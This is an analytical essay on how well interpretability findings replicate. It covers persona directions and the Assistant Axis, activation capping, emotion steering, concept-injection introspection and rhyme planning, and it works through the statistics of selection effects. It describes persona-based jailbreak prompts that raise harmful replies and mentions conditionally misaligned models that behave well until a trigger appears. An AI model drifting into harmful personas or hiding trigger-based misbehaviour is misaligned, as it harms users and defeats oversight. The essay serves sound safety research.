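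Méloux and colleagues consider even their own test a very low bar. They think the deeper problem is that several explanations often fit the data equally well. If a network has two pathways that can each produce a behaviour, a circuit containing either one will pass the usual checks. Using more prompts will make each measurement more precise, but it won't show which explanation is right.

### Which results get published

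In 2018, D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and colleagues applied the term "winner's curse" to machine learning in *Winner's Curse? On Pace, Progress, and Empirical Rigor*. They argued that the field rewarded papers for beating earlier methods and that its standards of evidence had not kept up with its pace. They pointed to several areas in which older methods caught up once researchers tuned them as carefully as the new ones. Unequal tuning is partly a selection problem. If a team reports the best of 100 settings for its own method and the best of three for a rival method, its own method benefits from more luck as well as more real improvement. Sculley and colleagues recommended that papers also report at least one negative result.

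That paper argued from examples and did not measure the publication filter. Nobody seems to have measured it in interpretability, either by the share of papers with negative results or by the number of projects that end without a paper. The field has no equivalent of psychology's comparison of ordinary papers with registered reports.

Interpretability researchers do publish negative results, including several of the papers above. But most of these papers criticize well-known methods, which makes them easier to publish than a report that one more direction had no effect. They show that researchers are willing to accept that a popular method is weaker than people thought. They are little evidence of how many unremarkable failures go unreported, and those are the failures that matter for premise 2.

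### Evidence that repeated selection does little harm

The best reason to doubt that selection matters much comes from machine learning. For years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same public test sets and mostly published the ones that scored highest. If selection inflates results, it should have inflated those scores.

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested whether a winner's curse had inflated the measured accuracy of image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and they concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder. If researchers had mostly been selecting classifiers for luck on the old test set, the later improvements should have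 shrunk on the new one. Instead, those improvements were even larger, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

The same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues published *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their scores on one test set repeatedly, but the organisers based the final ranking on another set, which they used only once. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first set. Horia Mania and colleagues offered a partial explanation in another 2019 paper. Classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so chance creates smaller differences between their scores, and choosing the highest scorer inflates its apparent performance less.

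These results are good evidence that repeated selection can be harmless, which fits the arithmetic of the winner's curse. On a test set of 10,000 images, a classifier with 90% accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 points, so the best of a million equally good classifiers would appear only about 1.5 points too accurate. But in the 40-prompt flattery study, the best of only 30 settings is 20 points too high.

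Benchmarks also leave researchers with fewer choices, because every entrant in a competition uses the same test items, labels and metric and can change only the model. An interpretability team often writes its own prompts and picks its own metric and judge, so it can improve its results by making the test easier as well as by improving the method. The team also has no organiser to keep a second test set for the final result.

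I expect the reassuring results to carry over to interpretability studies that use thousands of independent prompts and a standard test, or that find effects so large that luck hardly matters. I don't expect them to carry over to a study with a few dozen prompts and many settings, unless the team measured its final result on fresh data.

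## Persona directions retested

Several teams have studied persona directions since 2025, using similar methods on different models, so this research is a good test of whether early results shrink. Most of the studies use hundreds or thousands of replies, which limits the noise from single replies, but few cover more than three models.

### How researchers extract a persona direction

Runjin Chen and others introduced "persona vectors", which are directions for traits, in 2025. Their main examples were evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Researchers extract these vectors in the same way as the flattery direction, by subtracting one average activation from another. Before subtracting, they have a judge model score the replies and drop any that are incoherent or don't show what the instruction asked for.

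In January 2026, Lu and colleagues extended the method from traits to roles. They studied three open models from different companies: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. The judge separated replies that fully played the role from those in which the model still called itself an AI. The researchers kept either group if it had at least ten replies, so the average for a role that a model often declined to play may be based on far fewer than 1,200 replies.

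Their main result concerns the Assistant Axis, which runs from the average role to the model's default assistant. They calculated the axis using only the roles that the model fully played.

### How well persona space agrees across models

Lu and colleagues also looked for the main ways in which roles differ. They used principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the role averages spread out most, then the line at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. In all three models, the first component runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The default assistant is close to the reviewer and consultant end.

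The researchers compared models by measuring how strongly each role aligns with a given component in each model, then correlating those measurements between models. The first component correlates above 0.92 for every pair of models. The second correlates at 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. The third correlates at 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's third component is almost unrelated to theirs.

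The choice of roles probably doesn't explain the decline in correlation from 0.92 to 0.56. If the 275 roles were independent, the 95% intervals would be 0.90 to 0.94 and 0.47 to 0.64. But the decline may overstate how much the models differ. When two components explain similar amounts of variation, a small change in the data can swap or blend them. For example, if roles vary about as much from individual to collective as from informal to systematic, one model's second component may follow the individual-collective contrast and another's the informal-systematic contrast, even if both models represent both contrasts. Comparing the planes that the two components span in each model would show whether the components had been swapped or blended.

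The first component separated assistant-like roles from the rest in the three main models, but did not do so clearly in a fourth, Llama 3.1 70B. Three successes in four models give a 95% interval from 19% to 99% for the share of similar models in which the pattern holds. Because the first component can miss this distinction, Lu and colleagues recommend extracting the axis by subtraction, which always compares the assistant with other roles. In the three main models, the subtracted axis and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer.

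Nearly the same components appeared in the version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant, with a similarity of 0.93 for the first. The comparison used the assistant version's replies for both versions, so it shows that they process the same text similarly. It is weaker evidence that the earlier version would play the roles in the same way.

In later work by another team, *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction by subtracting average role-play activations from activations on assistant replies. It finds that steering individual sparse autoencoder features moves a model along this direction. The paper treats the direction as a measurement scale, not as the one true assistant direction. That seems right, since a different set of roles would give a somewhat different average to subtract.

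### Drift and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues used the axis to track conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another language model played the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and repeated this with three simulated users. The models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding, and mostly stayed there in those about writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI consciousness.

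*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found substantial persona drift in some of them during long coding sessions. This appears to contradict the result for coding, but both may be correct. *ContextEcho*'s sessions are much longer, with one test following models for up to 1,500 steps, and a model could stay stable for 15 turns and drift later. It also measures drift in the text the models write instead of in their activations.

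Lu and colleagues tested whether drift makes models more harmful. They asked each model to play a role and answer a harmless question, then asked it one of 440 harmful questions. They used 2,750 openings, ten for each role. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52.

The test used 1.2 million combinations of opening and harmful question, but the claim is about roles in general, so the relevant sample size is the number of roles, 275. Even if each role counts only once, the confidence interval around the correlation of 0.39 runs from about 0.28 to 0.49. With 275 roles, any correlation above 0.12 is significant, so reporting only significant results would hardly inflate a correlation of this size.

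These correlations mean that position on the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. The role itself also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful replies. A company that used the axis to detect harmful replies would therefore get many false alarms from harmless characters.

### How much selection inflated the capping result

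The most practical claim in the paper is that a method called activation capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing the models' abilities. Capping changes an activation only when it has moved too far from the assistant end:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, h·v is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise, the activation stays the same.

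Lu and colleagues had to choose τ and which layers to cap. They tried four values of τ, three widths for the block of capped layers, and block centres spaced two layers apart in Qwen and four apart in Llama. Qwen has 64 layers and Llama has 80, so there were at most 32 centres for Qwen and 20 for Llama. This gives at most 4 × 3 × 32 = 384 settings for Qwen and 4 × 3 × 20 = 240 for Llama. The true numbers are probably smaller, because a wide block doesn't fit at either end of the network.

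The researchers tested the settings on 1,100 jailbreak prompts, which try to get harmful replies by telling the model to play a character. They reported the result for the best setting on those same prompts, so some of the 60% could be luck.

Suppose that capping cuts the rate of harmful replies from 80% to 32%, a 60% reduction. (The actual starting rates ranged from 65% to 89% across the three models.) With 1,100 prompts, the standard error of the 32% rate is 1.4 percentage points. If all 384 settings were equally good and had independent errors, the best setting's measured rate would be 2.95 standard errors, or about 4 points, below its true rate. The true rate would then be 36%, and the true reduction 55%.

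This is close to a worst case because the settings were far from equally good, so only a few could have won by luck, and because they shared the same prompts, which makes their errors similar. If ten settings were about equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the inflation would be about 1.5 points, and the true reduction would be 58%. But the prompts came from 44 categories of harm, and prompts in the same category may succeed or fail together. A correlation of 0.05 within categories would raise the worst case from 4 points to 6.

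Selection therefore probably inflated the reduction by a few points at most. Other errors could easily be as large. The judge that labelled replies as harmful agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200. When the researchers ran their evaluations with different software, scores were consistently 2% to 3% worse.

The claim that capping did not reduce the models' abilities may be more overstated than the claim about harm. Lu and colleagues chose the setting with the best trade-off between harmful replies and total performance on four ability tests, so lucky scores on those tests also improved a setting's chance of being chosen. Two of the tests were small, with 541 and 171 questions. Some settings seemed to improve the models slightly, which could be a real benefit or noise. Anyone could check both claims by running the chosen setting on new prompts and questions, because the code is public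 and the paper gives the layers and the cap.

A bigger uncertainty is whether capping would work against other attacks. All 1,100 prompts came from one collection and were requests to adopt a persona, which capping is designed to prevent. The researchers also replayed four longer conversations, including two in which a simulated user is isolated or suicidal, and capping improved the replies in all four. But they had picked those conversations as examples of harmful behaviour and also used them to check the chosen setting. Even if the conversations had been a random sample, four successes out of four would be consistent with a success rate as low as 40%.

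Some models behave well until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Manifund's *assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models*, a funding proposal, describes plans to test capping on such models. Its preliminary experiments suggest that capping won't work on them. This evidence is weak, but models like these are the ones for which it is most important to know whether capping works.

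### Traits that are hard to steer

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* tests how well persona directions work beyond the first few traits studied. For each of its 53 traits, a judge scored how strongly the model showed the trait, from 0 to 100, with and without steering. A trait is *natural* if the model scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points from it. It is *steerable* if the model starts below 70 and gains at least 10. It is *intractable* if the model starts below 70 and gains less than 10, or if the method can't produce a usable direction.

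| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

The average gain across all traits was about 15 points in Qwen3-8B and 9 points in gpt-oss-20b. Selection can't explain much of this difference, because the audit covers every trait on its list in both models and averages each gain over all the layers tested instead of reporting only the best layer. The models themselves seem to differ, although gpt-oss-20b was also the judge.

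The audit suggests that early studies made the typical trait seem easier to steer than it is. Sycophancy and hallucination, two of the main examples from 2025, were among the three traits with the largest gains, and most of the other 51 responded less well. This resembles the winner's curse but does not depend on chance. The early measurements could all be accurate and the chosen traits simply easier to steer than most, in which case repeating the same experiments with more prompts would find no shrinkage.

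The usual method could not extract a direction for evil, the other main example, from gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write any evil replies and there was nothing to average. The researchers extracted a direction from a modified version of the model that did comply, and it worked in the original. A trait called "intractable" may therefore have a direction that the usual method failed to extract.

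### Directions that change with the persona

Researchers usually extract a trait direction while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, extracts directions for the same traits under different personas and finds that they change. The direction for assertiveness, for example, depends on which character the model is playing. The differences are consistent across traits, and they go along with differences in how well steering and probes work.

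If this holds widely, a probe for deception could be least reliable when a model has drifted from its assistant persona, which is when developers would most need it. Some failed replications would also be easy to misread. A team that set up the model with a different instruction might find a smaller effect because it had changed the persona, even if the original measurement was correct.

But two directions can differ a lot and still have similar effects. Other researchers used the role directions published by Lu and colleagues to reduce sycophancy in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, and compared them with a direction made specifically to control sycophancy. On average, the skeptic, judge and devil's advocate directions achieved 68% of the purpose-built direction's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, though none had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.17 with it.

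The comparison with random directions weakens the Qwen result. The researchers originally averaged the effects of ten random directions over every steering strength they had tried. They later added a fairer comparison, at the same strength as the role directions. They measured how strongly the model favoured the answer that agreed with the user, in log-odds. In Qwen, the three roles lowered this by 1.93 on average, and random directions lowered it by 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.91. If the effects of random directions follow a bell curve, about one in ten would lower it at least as much as the average role. In Gemma, the roles' average effect was three standard deviations beyond the random average, so chance is a much less plausible explanation there.

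The roles look much more specific when the metric is the share of sycophantic answers. In Qwen, that share fell by 13 points on average with the three roles and by less than 2 with random directions. The researchers also left four of their eleven real directions out of the main analysis after seeing the results, though they disclosed this and published the omitted results. Two of the omitted roles, scientist and contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma when the researchers steered towards them, but in Qwen only when they steered away from them.

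The Assistant Axis was another of the four. In Gemma, steering towards the assistant reduced sycophancy 43% as much as the purpose-built direction did, and in Qwen it reduced it 122% as much. This is some independent evidence that the axis affects behaviour beyond the tests Lu and colleagues used it for, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

### Persona directions during training

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when a model acquires these directions. They extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 copies of OLMo-3-7B, which its developers had published from different stages of training. Directions that could steer the model appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, the long initial phase when a model learns to predict text. Many of these early directions could also steer the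 finished assistant.

The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones. Like the sycophancy results, this suggests that researchers shouldn't treat a low similarity between two teams' directions as a failed replication unless steering also fails.

The steering tests used 20 prompts with ten replies each. The researchers tested significance across prompts rather than treating the 200 replies as independent. But 20 prompts is a small sample for estimating the size of an effect, so modest differences between traits or stages of training could be noise.

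The team then repeated the analysis on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. The main pattern held. Useful directions existed in the earliest available copy of the model, and most of them still worked in the finished assistant. Steering generally had larger effects on that assistant than on OLMo-3, and humour was easier to steer.

One result weakened in Apertus, where evil directions from before 13 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of training had almost no effect on the finished assistant. In OLMo-3, sycophantic replies became less indirect as training went on, meaning they less often avoided addressing a problem in the user's views. This decline did not occur in Apertus.

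The most striking finding, that the directions had appeared by 0.22% of the way through training, could not be tested on the second model, Apertus, because its first published copy comes from the 1.4% point. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also point out that their method needs a model that can already write coherent text, so the directions may exist before the method can detect them.

### Emotion directions that steered the wrong way

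The clearest reversal comes from an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic researchers had found directions for emotions in the model and reported that steering with them changed which activities it preferred. Hong repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, generating 205,200 stories about 171 emotions and extracting a direction for each emotion.

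To measure preferences, Hong had the model choose between every pair of 64 activities, then used the choices to give each activity an Elo rating, like those of chess players. The emotion directions predicted these ratings about as well in Llama as in Claude. The correlation between an activity's rating and how strongly it activated the direction for a positive emotion was 0.70 in Llama (for "content") and 0.71 in Claude (for "blissful"). For "hostile", the correlation was −0.71 in Llama and −0.74 in Claude.

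Hong then steered the model with 35 of the emotions while it read about half of the activities. In Claude, adding emotions that went with high ratings also raised the ratings, with a correlation of 0.85 across emotions. In Llama, the correlation was −0.962, and only 3 of the 35 emotions moved the ratings in the expected direction.

The effects were also much smaller in Llama. Steering with "blissful" raised Claude's ratings by 212 points on average, while steering with "content" lowered Llama's by 4.6. Hong attributes this to Llama's weaker preferences, which give it a narrower range of ratings. But Llama's range is only 3.6 times narrower, and the effect is 46 times smaller, so most of the difference is unexplained.

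Hong explains the reversed sign by arguing that positive emotions made Llama prefer helpful activities more, but made it reject unsafe ones so strongly that the average fell. If so, the result depends on the mix of activities, and a study that measured only helpful ones would have found the expected sign. Hong also argues that the strong correlation confirms a causal effect, even with the sign reversed. The correlation does suggest that steering has a systematic effect in Llama, but the original claim included the direction of that effect. Under Hong's test for this step, any correlation stronger than 0.4 passes, whether positive or negative. The steering may also have been too strong, since it added a vector half as long as the typical activation. Repeating the experiment at several strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

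This study's history is especially relevant to the winner's curse. Hong first ran a smaller version on several models, with 30 emotions and 1,500 stories, and Llama 3.1 8B did best overall. In that run, all ten emotions tested moved the ratings in the expected direction, with a correlation of 0.868. Hong then chose Llama for the full study, where the steering result reversed.

This early result did not hold up in the larger run, though many of the others improved, probably because more stories gave more accurate directions. For example, the share of scenarios in which the right emotion direction responded most strongly rose from 6 out of 12 to 9 out of 12. The change in sign is hard to attribute to chance in individual emotions. If only 3 in 35 emotions really had the expected sign, finding it in ten out of ten would be practically impossible. More likely, some change between the two runs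 flipped most of the emotions together, so the ten matching signs were closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

### Whether persona space is curved

Most of this research treats personas as points in flat space, where the natural path between two of them is a straight line. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, argue that the space is curved. They averaged activations for about 2,000 personas in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then measured the distance between two personas along a path through other personas, as one measures the distance between two cities by road. They counted a step as longer if it went in a direction in which personas rarely differ.

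The test used three personas at a time, two that behaved similarly and one that behaved very differently, and measured how often the similar pair was closer in activation space. Guessing would be right half the time. In Llama, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and the new distance 68.2%. The new distance also beat straight-line distance by 5.5 points in Qwen and 5.1 in Mistral.

Part of the improvement doesn't need curvature. A distance that only stretches the flat space, so that rare differences count for more, got 64.3% of comparisons right in Llama. Paths through other personas without the stretching got 65.8%. The comparisons were meant to be easy, because the third persona had to be at least three times as far in behaviour as the second. Since the best distance still got about a third of them wrong, activations at one layer seem to give only a rough guide to how similarly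 two personas behave.

None of this refutes the Assistant Axis, which Xu and colleagues did not test. They also find that their method has little advantage where the space is nearly flat. Even in a curved space, a straight line can be useful for steering, just as a flat map is useful within a city.

### Which results held

Measuring the winner's curse directly requires a direct replication of a selected result. None of the retests by other teams is a direct replication, and most test whether a result generalises to a different model. Hong's two runs come closest, but the number of stories and emotions changed between them.

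Comparing two results also requires measuring their effect sizes the same way. Of the retests below, those on OLMo-3 and Apertus are the most comparable, because one team used the same traits and the same 0-to-100 scale for both.

| Claim | Retest | Outcome | Same effect size measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main difference between roles is how assistant-like they are | Lu and colleagues, four models | Held in three, not in the fourth | Yes for the first three |
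| Models stay near the assistant persona while coding | *ContextEcho*, 23 models | Weakened for long sessions | No: text instead of activations |
| Distance from the assistant persona predicts harmful replies | None | Untested by others | – |
| Capping cuts harmful replies by nearly 60% | None on fresh prompts | Untested | – |
| Persona directions can steer a wide range of traits | *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, 53 traits in two models | Held for many traits, weaker in the second model | Yes between the two models, not with earlier studies |
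| Trait directions work whatever the persona | *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* | Weakened | No: it compares directions as well as effects |
| Early directions steer the finished assistant | Moskvoretskii and colleagues, Apertus | Held, except for evil | Yes |
| Directions form within 0.22% of initial training | Moskvoretskii and colleagues, Apertus | Untested: the first copy is too late | – |
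| Sycophancy becomes less indirect during training | Moskvoretskii and colleagues, Apertus | Not found | Yes |
| Emotion directions predict preferences | Hong, Llama | Held | Yes, though with "content" in place of "blissful" |
| Steering with emotions shifts preferences the expected way | Hong, Llama | Reversed | Yes for the correlation, not for the rating points |
| Persona space is curved | None | Untested by others | – |

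## Introspection and planning results retested on other models

Researchers outside Anthropic have also retested two well-known findings about its Claude models. One is that Claude can sometimes detect when someone has altered its activations. The other is that Claude chooses a rhyme before it starts writing the line that ends with it. These researchers can't access Claude's activations, so they used other models to test whether the findings generalise.

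### How concept injection works

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model can report on its own internal states. A model's description of its thoughts is weak evidence by itself, because its training text is full of people describing theirs. Lindsey therefore used concept injection, a form of steering that adds a known concept to the model's activations, and checked whether the model reported that concept.

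To get a direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before its reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. To inject the thought, Lindsey added the direction to the model's activations, starting just before this question and continuing throughout the reply.

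A judge model counted a trial as a success only if the reply met four criteria:

- It reported an injected thought.
- It named the right concept.
- It reported the thought before mentioning the concept.
- It was coherent.

The third criterion excludes cases where a model starts talking about bread for no reason and then infers from its own words that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four criteria in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one.

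Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, so a success rate of 20% has a 95% interval from 11% to 33%. The 20% comes from the best combination, so luck probably inflated it a little. Success peaked sharply at one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and two of the four strengths did about equally well there. If only those two settings had a real chance of giving the highest rate, the expected inflation is about 3 percentage points. A slightly different prompt gave 18% in another 50 trials, so the original figure was probably not far off.

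A bigger change to the prompt had a larger effect. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

### What 0 out of 400 can rule out

In 2026, an independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available Llama model, and found no successes in 400 trials judged by the same four criteria. The model also made no false reports in 80 trials without an injection.

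The 400 trials covered two concepts ("love" and "all caps"), five strengths and two prompt formats, so each combination had 20 trials. If the true success rate for one combination were 20%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The lack of successes in each combination is therefore decent evidence against a rate as high as Claude's at that setting.

But Claude reached 20% only at its best setting, and most settings should fail even in a model that can detect injections. Weak injections left Llama's replies coherent but with no trace of the concept, while strong ones made it repeat words like "caps" in nonsensical text. Any successes would therefore fall in a narrow range between the two. The researcher tested that range in smaller steps and tried three other layers, again without success.

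Two concepts are also a very small sample. Suppose injection works every time for one concept in five and never for the rest. The average success rate is 20%, but two randomly chosen concepts will both fail 64% of the time, however many trials each one gets. Real concepts do differ this much. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports injecting 500 concepts into Google's Gemma 3 27B, which detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. Neither "love" nor "all caps" was among the 50 words behind Lindsey's 20%, although "all caps" was one of his hand-picked examples.

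The choice of layer may be the best explanation for the null result. The researcher mostly injected concepts at layer 84 of 126 because a similar depth had worked best in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts at eight layers. The model reported an injection and named the right concept in 12.9% of coherent replies at layer 30, compared with 0.7% at layer 80.

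If the true success rate were 0.7%, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time. The real chance of seeing none is higher, because Lederman and Mahowald graded more leniently and left incoherent replies out of their percentages. The null result is therefore not very surprising for that part of the network, and a test at layer 30 would have been more informative.

The researcher also suggested that the effect could have been disrupted by storing the model's weights at reduced precision, which they did to save memory, or by using different injection software from Anthropic's. They tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular way of training Claude, but this is hard to reconcile with the successes at layer 30 in the same Llama model.

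### Detecting an injection and knowing what it was

The 12.9% for Llama isn't comparable with Claude's 20%. Lederman and Mahowald divide successes by the number of coherent replies, while Lindsey divides by all replies. If 40 of 100 replies are coherent and 5 of those succeed, the rate is 12.5% by the first method and 5% by the second. Lederman and Mahowald also average over four strengths, while Lindsey's figure is the result at the best one. They also gave credit for naming a related concept, so a model that always guessed "apple" could score a success on "banana".

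When Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't tell what it is. On this view, when a model names the right concept, it does so because steering has its usual effect of making the model more likely to mention that concept.

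They tested this by switching off the steering before Qwen began its reply. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but when the injection was in the second half of the network, it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. An earlier result from Lindsey fits this account. Random directions, which stand for no particular concept, also led Claude to report an injection, though less often and only when the injections were much larger.

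Even detection needs a better null baseline than trials without steering, because steering could make a model say yes to almost anything. Lindsey checked this with simple questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and found no increase in yes answers. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original prompt. At one layer and steering strength, Qwen claimed to have hands it could feel in 29% of coherent replies, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than it appears when compared with zero.

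Lederman and Mahowald became less confident in one of their own interpretations after testing the effect of prompt length. When steered at some early layers, Qwen reported injections in itself much more often than in another model whose conversation it had read. They first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state, but the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, its reports fell to about the same level. A gap remained in many cases with a shorter prompt about another model, so the interpretation may still be right. Testing more concepts would not have exposed the problem, because the prompts differed in length for every concept.

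Macar and colleagues provide more evidence that the detection is real, although Lindsey advised them, so their study isn't fully independent. Gemma made no false reports with the standard prompt or with several variants. Before assistant training, it reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. This matches Lindsey's finding that Claude models without assistant training could not do the task.

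The success rate also depends heavily on how developers train a model to talk about itself. Gemma detected 10.8% of moderate-strength injections and both detected and named 4.6%. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and correct naming to 24.1%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. So there is no reason to expect a different model to succeed 20% of the time, even if the underlying mechanism is the same.

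### A two-concept result repeated with nine

One of these results has been repeated on the same model. The blog post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, on vgel.me, injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller model. It steered the model only in the first part of a conversation, before the question. Instead of collecting replies, it measured the probability that the model would answer "yes".

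Injecting "cat" raised this probability from 0.15% to only 0.52%. When the prompt included a text explaining how a model could introspect, the probability rose from 0.8% to 53% for "cat" and to 20% for "bread".

The author and others then tested nine concepts, including "cat" and "bread", with ten versions of each direction. *Latent Introspection* (2026), by Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, reports an average of 39.9% with the explanatory text. The earlier average for "cat" and "bread" was 37%, so the typical effect was slightly larger in the bigger study. The effect appears to have shrunk by a quarter only if the new average is compared with the earlier "cat" result alone.

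The evidence that the effect is specific to introspection weakened. The blog post had used control questions that the model reliably answered "no", and steering barely changed those answers. The paper added questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Steering shifted the answers to these by up to 25.8 points, and with some prompts it shifted them more than it shifted the answers about injection.

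The benefit of the explanatory text also depended on the model and the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, the text lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With a vaguer question, meaningless filler of the same length helped Qwen more than the explanation did.

| Study | Model | Concepts | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | All four criteria, at the best setting | About 20% of trials |
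| Independent repeat | Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | All four criteria, over all settings | 0 of 400 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 821 | Reports and names it, at the best layer | 12.9% of coherent replies |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 500 | Reports and names it, at a moderate strength | 4.6% of trials |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 9 | Probability of "yes", with explanatory text | 39.9% |

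Only the first two rows use the same definition of success, and even they cover different concepts and settings. The claim that some models can detect injections has held up in several model families, but the claim that they recognise the injected concept is more doubtful. The 20% figure remains untested because a direct replication would need access to the same Claude models.

### How Claude seemed to plan a rhyme

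A model writing a rhyming line can either improvise, choosing the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or plan, choosing the word first and writing the line to lead up to it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes their experiments and tests the result on smaller open models.

The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They looked for a plan with a cross-layer transcoder. This is an additional network, related to a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites a model's computations as features, each of which can affect several layers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing those features and injecting one for "green" changed the ending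 only when the researchers intervened at the line break. This result about position came from a single poem.

The researchers also injected features for chosen words into 25 randomly selected poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 is 17.5, the figure must be rounded or include several attempts per poem. If it represents 25 independent results, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 84%. A repeat on the same model could easily find 55%, which would still be a large effect. Whether Claude always plans is less certain, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

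### Three tiers of effect size

Jacopin used four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and several public transcoders, in seven set-ups. In each, Jacopin suppressed features for the poem's natural rhyme and injected one for a different rhyme, repeating this at every position in the prompt and at eight strengths. Each time, Jacopin measured the probability that the next word would be the injected rhyme.

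Jacopin sorted the results into tiers by final probability, because the starting probabilities were so small that ratios would have been misleading. In one set-up, the intervention made the word 157 times as likely, but its probability was still under 5 in a million. The lowest tier is named after logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

| Tier | Probability of the injected word | Set-ups |
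|---|---|---|
| Behavioural: can change what the model writes | At least 0.1 | 2 (0.48 and 0.85) |
| Marginal | 0.001 to 0.1 | 1 (0.009) |
| Logit-only: measurable, but with no visible effect on the text | Below 0.001 | 4 (at most 0.0000045) |

As in Claude, the intervention worked at just one position in each of the seven set-ups. But that position was the last in the prompt in six set-ups and the second to last in the seventh, never the line break. An intervention so close to the rhyme can push the model towards a word directly, so its success is not evidence of a plan.

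The position may not even be specific to rhymes. Jacopin also injected random features and measured how much each raised the probability of the word it most strongly promotes. These features, too, usually had their greatest effect at the end of the prompt, but none raised its word's probability above 0.003, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 for the rhyme features in the two behavioural set-ups.

Those two figures are not typical either. Each came from one prompt at the best of eight strengths. Jacopin also analysed 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature at a single fixed strength, and only 28 (6%) reached the behavioural tier. Sampling noise in the replies can't explain this gap, because Jacopin read the probabilities directly from the model. Some features work much better than others. In another set-up, changing the injected feature turned a 3.5-fold increase into a 33,860-fold increase.

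### Steering at the line break

In these first tests, the prompt stopped just before the rhyme, so the model had nothing left to plan. Jacopin then ended the prompt at the line break, steered the model at that point, and had it write the whole last line.

An early version of this experiment used one prompt per set-up and 20 lines per condition, which was too few to distinguish a rate near zero from one of almost 40%. After reviewers questioned its statistical power, Jacopin generated 8,640 lines in four set-ups, with several prompts in three of them.

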